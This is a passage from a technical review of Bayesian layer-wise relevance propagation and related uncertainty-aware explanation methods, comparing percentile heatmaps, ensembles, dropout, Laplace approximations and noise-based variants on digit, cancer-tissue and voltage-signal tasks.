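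The intersection's AUC of 0.16 is far worse than random. A digit pixel has lower relevance than a background pixel about 84% of the time. The heatmap still contains a lot of information about where the digit is, because reversing all its signs would raise its AUC to 0.84, close to the union's 0.88.

This near-symmetry may arise because relevance varies widely around zero on the digit across the sampled networks, but varies less in the background. The paper does not discuss this explanation. If it is right, the 5th percentile would be very negative on the digit and the 95th very positive, while the average would hardly distinguish digit from background in AUC. All three predictions match the table. The union's high AUC may therefore reflect where relevance varies most across the networks, more than where it consistently supports the label.

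A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is good. Samek and colleagues illustrated this with a heatmap that highlights an entire handwritten 3. The heatmap locates the digit perfectly but doesn't show what distinguishes it from an 8 or a 9, such as the missing strokes on the left.

The Laplace results are an exception to the claim that the intersection has the best mass accuracy. Its score of 0.78 is below the baseline's 0.85, and its standard deviation is 0.41. For a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.78, the largest possible standard deviation is

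$$\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22} \approx 0.41.$$

A spread this large is possible only if nearly every image scores close to 0 or close to 1, so in roughly a fifth of the images the intersection heatmap had almost no positive relevance on the digit. Either the few red pixels were all in the background, or there were none and the calculation recorded a zero. The paper doesn't report which happened. If there were no red pixels, the low average would mean that the intersection was often empty, not that it highlighted the wrong part of the image.

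With the ensemble and with dropout, UAI+ (the share of networks that give a pixel clearly positive relevance) scores between the intersection and the union on both mass accuracy and AUC. With dropout, it is also the only summary that beats the baseline on both. With Laplace, its mass accuracy is slightly higher than the intersection's and the union's but lower than the baseline's, while its AUC is much higher than the baseline's.

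For ordinary photographs, the successor paper has example heatmaps but no scores. In a picture of a cat, the baseline highlights almost the whole animal but not the whiskers. The intersection keeps only the eyes and nose, and the union adds the whiskers.

### Locating cancer cells

The successor's pathology test used 22,302 patches of tissue from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Bykov and colleagues trained a VGG16 on 17,884 of them to tell cancer from other tissue. It was 87% accurate on the rest, with an F1 score of 0.82. For some of the cancer patches, experts had marked individual cancer cells, and the AUC measures how well each heatmap picks these out:

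| Heatmap | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |
| Average | 0.664 |
| Baseline | 0.653 |

The AUC rises with every step up in percentile. The 5th-percentile heatmap, which the 2020 paper suggested for critical applications, locates cancer cells less well than the ordinary heatmap. The 25th-percentile heatmap matches the ordinary one, and those from the median upwards do better.

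The standard deviations are all about 0.17, more than twice the gap between the 99th percentile and the baseline. They describe how much the AUC varies between images, and all the heatmaps were evaluated on the same easy and difficult images. The 99th percentile could still be better on nearly every image, or much better on some and worse on others. Distinguishing these cases would require the differences for each image, which the paper does not report. It also doesn't give the number of images with marked cells.

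The 5th percentile is above 0.5 in this test, although it was far below 0.5 on the digits. The journal version describes the heatmaps in this test as thresholded. If this means that negative relevances count as zero, as they did for Hägele and colleagues, a cancer cell with negative relevance ties with the background instead of ranking below it. A heatmap that misses most of the cells would then score close to 0.5.

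### Why the cautious heatmaps win one test and lose another

Pixel-flipping and the cancer test measure different things. A heatmap does well early in pixel-flipping if its top-ranked pixels affect the network's prediction, even if it misses many others that do. It gets a high AUC on cancer tissue only if it ranks nearly all the cancer cells above everything else, whether or not they were needed for the prediction.

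Imagine a patch with 10 cancer cells and 90 healthy ones. Almost every sampled network uses the same 3 cancer cells, so the intersection heatmap gives these equal positive relevance and everything else zero. All its positive relevance is on cancer, which makes its mass accuracy 1. But 7 of the 10 cancer cells tie with the healthy ones, so its AUC is only

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

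The union heatmap marks all 10 cancer cells and 20 healthy ones equally, so its mass accuracy falls to 10/30, or 0.33. Each cancer cell now outranks 70 of the 90 healthy cells and ties with the other 20, so the AUC rises to 0.89. The cautious heatmap would also do well at the start of pixel-flipping if the prediction depends mostly on those 3 cells.

Hägele and colleagues stated that this use of AUC assumes an ideal model takes all the cancer cells into account. Arras and colleagues object to a related kind of score because it favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, while a classifier may rely on only part of it. A network deciding whether a patch contains any cancer can rely on a few obvious cells. A heatmap showing only those cells may describe the network correctly but map the tumour poorly.

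Under this interpretation, the two sets of results are compatible. The digit test supports it, because the intersection usually has the best mass accuracy there and always has the worst AUC. It is still only an interpretation, because the experiments also used different networks and images, and Bykov and colleagues did not report pixel-flipping for the pathology network.

The AUC results support Höhne's recommendation of permissive heatmaps for screening. Her case for cautious heatmaps in diagnosis depends on precision. She and her colleagues reported mass accuracy, which measures precision, only for the digits.

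## Does the spread show how reliable an explanation is?

The method of Bykov and colleagues measures only how much the sampled networks disagree about each pixel's relevance. If the samples represent the true posterior, the spread at a pixel shows how uncertain its relevance remains given the training data. The spread does not show how likely the heatmap is to misdescribe the network in use, though a user might read it that way. Even a perfect posterior would not reveal an error that the attribution method makes in every network.

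### Agreement on a wrong heatmap

Suppose that a correct explanation of each network would give a pixel the relevance $R^*(W)$, and that a biased attribution method always adds an error $b$. The variance across networks is then

$$\mathrm{Var}_W\big[R^*(W) + b\big] = \mathrm{Var}_W\big[R^*(W)\big],$$

so the error has no effect on the spread. In the extreme case, a method that ignored the weights and traced the edges in the picture would produce the same heatmap for every network. The spread would be zero, and the heatmap would describe none of them.

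A small spread is therefore a poor reason to prefer one attribution method to another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) combined four ways of sampling networks with two attribution methods on small photographs and pictures of faces. In the example images, Guided Backpropagation varied less from network to network than integrated gradients, and Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that its explanations were highly confident. They gave no summary figures for this difference. If the difference holds generally, Guided Backpropagation might be more reliable, or it might react less to changes in the weights.

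The Laplace study of voltage signals by Chen and colleagues contains a real example of a shared fault. Their attribution method, occlusion, sets part of a signal to zero. In an interruption the voltage is already close to zero, so this changes little and every sampled network gives the interruption low relevance. They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the highlighted stretch and the true disturbance divided by the total stretch the two cover. The ordinary map scored 0.38. The percentile maps scored between 0.34 at the 5th percentile and 0.17 at the 95th, so none of them corrected the fault.

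Chen and colleagues also used 300 signals to test whether the maps describe the classifier. In a version of pixel-flipping that deletes stretches of signal, the average map did best, with an area under the curve of 0.263 (lower is better), while the ordinary map and the 5th-percentile map both had 0.294. They then compared each stretch's relevance with how far the probability fell when only that stretch was removed. The ordinary map had the highest rank correlation, 0.22, against 0.17 for the 5th percentile and 0.16 for the average. The features that sampled networks agree on were therefore not consistently a better guide to what the classifier used.

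### Do the samples represent the posterior?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, split the error in an estimated explanation into two parts. Let $P$ be the explanation distribution under the true posterior and $Q$ the one under the approximation. Let $m_S$ be the average relevance of a pixel over $S$ sampled heatmaps, and $m_P$ its mean under $P$. For any small $\delta$, the chance that the following bound fails is at most $\delta$:

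$$|m_S - m_P| \le W_1(P,Q) + D\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2S)}.$$

The first term on the right is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn $Q$ into $P$. It measures the error from approximating the posterior. The second term is the error from finite sampling, where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two heatmaps. For 95% probability, the second term is 0.14$D$ with 100 samples and 0.014$D$ with 10,000. Drawing more samples does not change the first term, and estimating it directly would require a trustworthy reference for $P$.

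Chen and colleagues point out that the bound applies to averages but not to percentiles. Suppose a pixel has relevance 1 in 94% of networks and −1 in the other 6%. Its mean is 0.88 and its 5th percentile is −1. If the approximation puts only 4% of networks at −1, the mean rises to 0.92, but the 5th percentile jumps to 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.04. A small error in the posterior can therefore turn a pixel from blue to red in the cautious heatmap.

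The framework gives a different guarantee for percentiles. If one sorts $S$ relevances at a pixel, the band between the $k$th and the $l$th contains the relevance from one further sample with probability at least $(l-k)/(S+1)$. With 100 samples, the band from the 5th to the 95th value covers about 89%. In a test on new samples, dropout bands covered 82.1%, as expected with fewer than 100 samples, and Laplace bands covered 81.7% against an expected 83.1%. But the new samples come from the same approximation as the old ones, so even a very poor approximation could pass this test.

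Tests give good reason to doubt the approximations. Under Bayes' theorem, learning from two batches of data in turn must give the same posterior as learning from both at once. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, tested this and related properties on synthetic regression and real image classification. They found that four common methods (the Laplace approximation, variational inference, SWAG and SGLD) did not update consistently and lost information from old data. The methods' predictions also broke coherence rules that a Bayesian model should satisfy.

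Bykov and Höhne used only one of those four methods, Laplace. Pituk and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to models that continue to learn, whereas B-LRP explains a network that has finished training. Still, the results from Pituk and colleagues are a reason not to read a positive 5th percentile as a 95% probability, given the data, that the pixel has positive relevance.

The width of a Laplace posterior can also depend heavily on tuning. In the framework paper, Chen and colleagues multiplied the measured curvature by 17.5 billion, because the sampled networks would otherwise have varied too much. They chose this factor to make the sampled networks' confidence match the confidence observed on validation data. For weights whose variance depends mainly on the curvature, this scaling shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of about 130,000. This is a sensible way to obtain working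 networks, but the calibration then largely determines the spread.

With dropout, the spread depends on where the dropout layers are. Standard VGG16 has them only after its first two fully connected layers, near the output, and not in the earlier convolutional layers, which detect edges, textures and shapes. All the sampled networks behind the castle heatmap therefore share the same convolutional filters, and their spread reflects only different ways of combining the same visual features. The same limit applies to the watermark on the horse photographs. For their later pathology test, Bykov and colleagues added dropout at two places in the convolutional part, so the spread in that test covers more of the network.

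Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, including Höhne, also compared approximations directly in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). They used feature visualisations, which are artificial images optimised to activate part of a network strongly, and trained another network to measure how different these images were. MC dropout at common rates gave more diverse features than MultiSWAG, which combines ten Gaussians from separate training runs. This may be surprising, since all the dropout samples come from one trained network. A wide spread may therefore come from the choice of approximation, and does not prove that the approximation covers more of the posterior.

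The diversity correlated strongly with uncertainty about the prediction. In one example, only four of ten sampled networks recognised a picture of a farm. The visualisations for the other six contained shapes like farm animals, but the picture had no animals in it. When Grinwald and colleagues pasted in a tiny sheep, all ten networks labelled the picture a farm.

### Would ordinary noise do as well?

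In *SmoothLRP*, a 2021 conference paper, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues left the network unchanged and added random noise to the input, then averaged the LRP heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of each picture. They judged the results comparable to B-LRP and inferred that accounting for uncertainty in the model does not improve explanations. They describe their results as preliminary and present the comparison for only one picture, the same castle, which is too little to show that the two methods are equivalent.

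Sampling weights and adding input noise also measure different things. In the earlier LRP example, one plausible pair of weights gave the neuron's second input negative relevance and the other pair gave it positive relevance. Sampling weights can reveal this ambiguity, but small input noise can't, because it doesn't change the sign under either pair.

Input noise can also help detect adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Raulf and colleagues found that relevance varied more across noisy copies of these pictures than across noisy copies of unaltered ones. They set a threshold on this variance using 20 other pictures and their altered versions, and used it to detect 138 of 253 adversarial examples. By repeatedly turning the 1,000 most variable pixels white, they restored the correct label for 44 of the 138. Spread can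 therefore be informative without a posterior, although detecting just over half of the attacks is a modest result.

Bykov and Höhne also developed a version that adds noise to the weights. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiplied each weight by a random number centred on 1 and averaged the resulting heatmaps. They recommended increasing the noise until the network lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance. On digits pasted onto photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.73 for locating the digit, input noise and weight noise each scored 0.83, and the two combined scored 0.84.

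In the 2025 journal version, Bykov and colleagues reply that such weight noise "is not tied to a Bayesian posterior" and so can't give summaries consistent with one. NoiseGrad does apply the same relative amount of noise to every weight, no matter how tightly the data constrain that weight. But the 2021 paper presented this noise as a crude approximation to a widened posterior, in the spirit of MC dropout, and the 2020 paper describes dropout as multiplicative noise on the weights.

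The remaining difference is that a network trained with dropout has adapted to that noise during training, and Gal and Ghahramani's proof relies on this. Dropout therefore has a stronger theoretical basis for being called Bayesian. This does not establish that it also gives better heatmaps, and the main score tables in the journal version do not include NoiseGrad.

### Does a wide spread warn of a bad explanation?

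One difficulty is that the most variable features are often the most important ones. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro ranked pixels once by their mean relevance and once by its standard deviation. They then applied pixel-flipping in each order, along with the reverse test of restoring pixels to a noisy picture. For a deep ensemble with Guided Backpropagation, averaging their results over the ten classes of photographs gives these areas under the curve:

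| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relevance | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The two rankings are about equally good at finding pixels that matter to the prediction. A user who dismissed the pixels with the largest standard deviation would ignore much of the evidence behind the prediction.

Voltage interruptions are a more striking case, because the ensemble's disagreement located the interruption better than its average explanation did. In the framework paper, Chen and colleagues mapped the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean). This map overlapped the true interruption with an IoU of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the average relevance.

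The best approximation differs between the two papers by Chen's group. Both use occlusion on 15 types of disturbance. In the framework paper, averaging the maps of a five-network ensemble raised the overall IoU from 0.651 to 0.671, while Laplace made almost no difference. In the Laplace study, which used a larger network, the ensemble's average map lowered the IoU from 0.718 to 0.699. The 25th-percentile Laplace map matched the ordinary map on IoU. The 5th-percentile map placed 0.691 of its total relevance on the disturbance, compared with 0.671 for the ordinary map.

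Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different networks and to using percentiles instead of averages. Percentiles can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble's average map also went from better than the ordinary map to worse. A good result for one approximation on one network is therefore weak evidence about other approximations or networks.

The Laplace study also misdescribes the earlier work. Its comparison table lists the two papers by Bykov and Höhne as tied to LRP and Bayesian training, and as lacking tests against known locations. But Bykov and colleagues trained every network in the 2020 paper without Bayesian methods. They write that B-LRP applies only to networks trained by Bayesian learning, but in the next sentence they explain how to convert ordinary networks after training, including with the Laplace approximation. The successor paper uses other attribution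 methods and includes tests against known locations for digits and cancer cells. Chen and colleagues add an application to electrical signals and tests of whether the spread grows when a classifier has difficulty.

In one of these tests, they added noise to signals for a classifier that had trained only on clean ones. The band is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over each signal:

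| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy | Mean band width |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 98.3% | 0.117 |
| 30 dB | 50.3% | 0.138 |
| 20 dB | 30.0% | 0.134 |
| 10 dB | 12.4% | 0.155 |

The bands are wider under noise, as Chen and colleagues report, but they widened by only a third while accuracy fell by 86 percentage points. Between 30 and 20 dB, accuracy fell by 20 points and the band became slightly narrower. A user looking only at the band width would have had little warning of how badly the classifier was failing.

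The spread was more useful for real recordings from a Spanish power network. A randomly chosen recording had a wider band than a random synthetic signal 73% of the time. Predictive entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty about the label, was higher for the recording only 61% of the time. For signals with an unusual mains frequency, entropy did better, at 73% to 80%, and band width was close to the 50% expected by chance. The spread of explanations can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs that predictive entropy mostly misses.

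However, an unfamiliar input does not always have a bad explanation, so a more direct test would check, for each signal, whether wide bands accompany inaccurate maps. In the framework paper, Chen and colleagues leave external criteria for judging explanation uncertainty to future work and say that the patterns remain untested on much larger models. Their networks were convolutional, as were all the image classifiers in the other studies, so the results don't show how the spread behaves in transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

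These studies also contain little evidence about users. Raulf and colleagues asked six people which of two heatmaps better explained a label, but they compared only ordinary and smoothed LRP, not B-LRP. People tended to prefer ordinary LRP when its heatmap showed more edges and detail, but these features don't indicate whether a heatmap is right. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro leave human evaluation to later work, and Bykov and colleagues list the lack of a full human evaluation among their limitations.

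### How the authors narrowed their claims

In 2020, Bykov and colleagues wrote that positive relevance at the 5th percentile is "strong evidence" that a pixel is relevant. They also wrote that B-LRP reveals the varying importance of the learner's prediction strategies. In the 2025 journal version, they aim only to show how explanations vary under an approximate posterior, "without making claims about identifying ground-truth decision modes". They add that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation.

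The narrower claim fits the evidence better, but the journal version's introduction still says that the experiments revealed "multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies" and that the method makes the different modes visible. That wording goes too far. In the Laplace study, Chen and colleagues divided 500 sampled explanations of one voltage signal into five clusters with visibly different patterns. All 500 came from a Gaussian with a single peak, so the clusters could not have been separate modes of the posterior.
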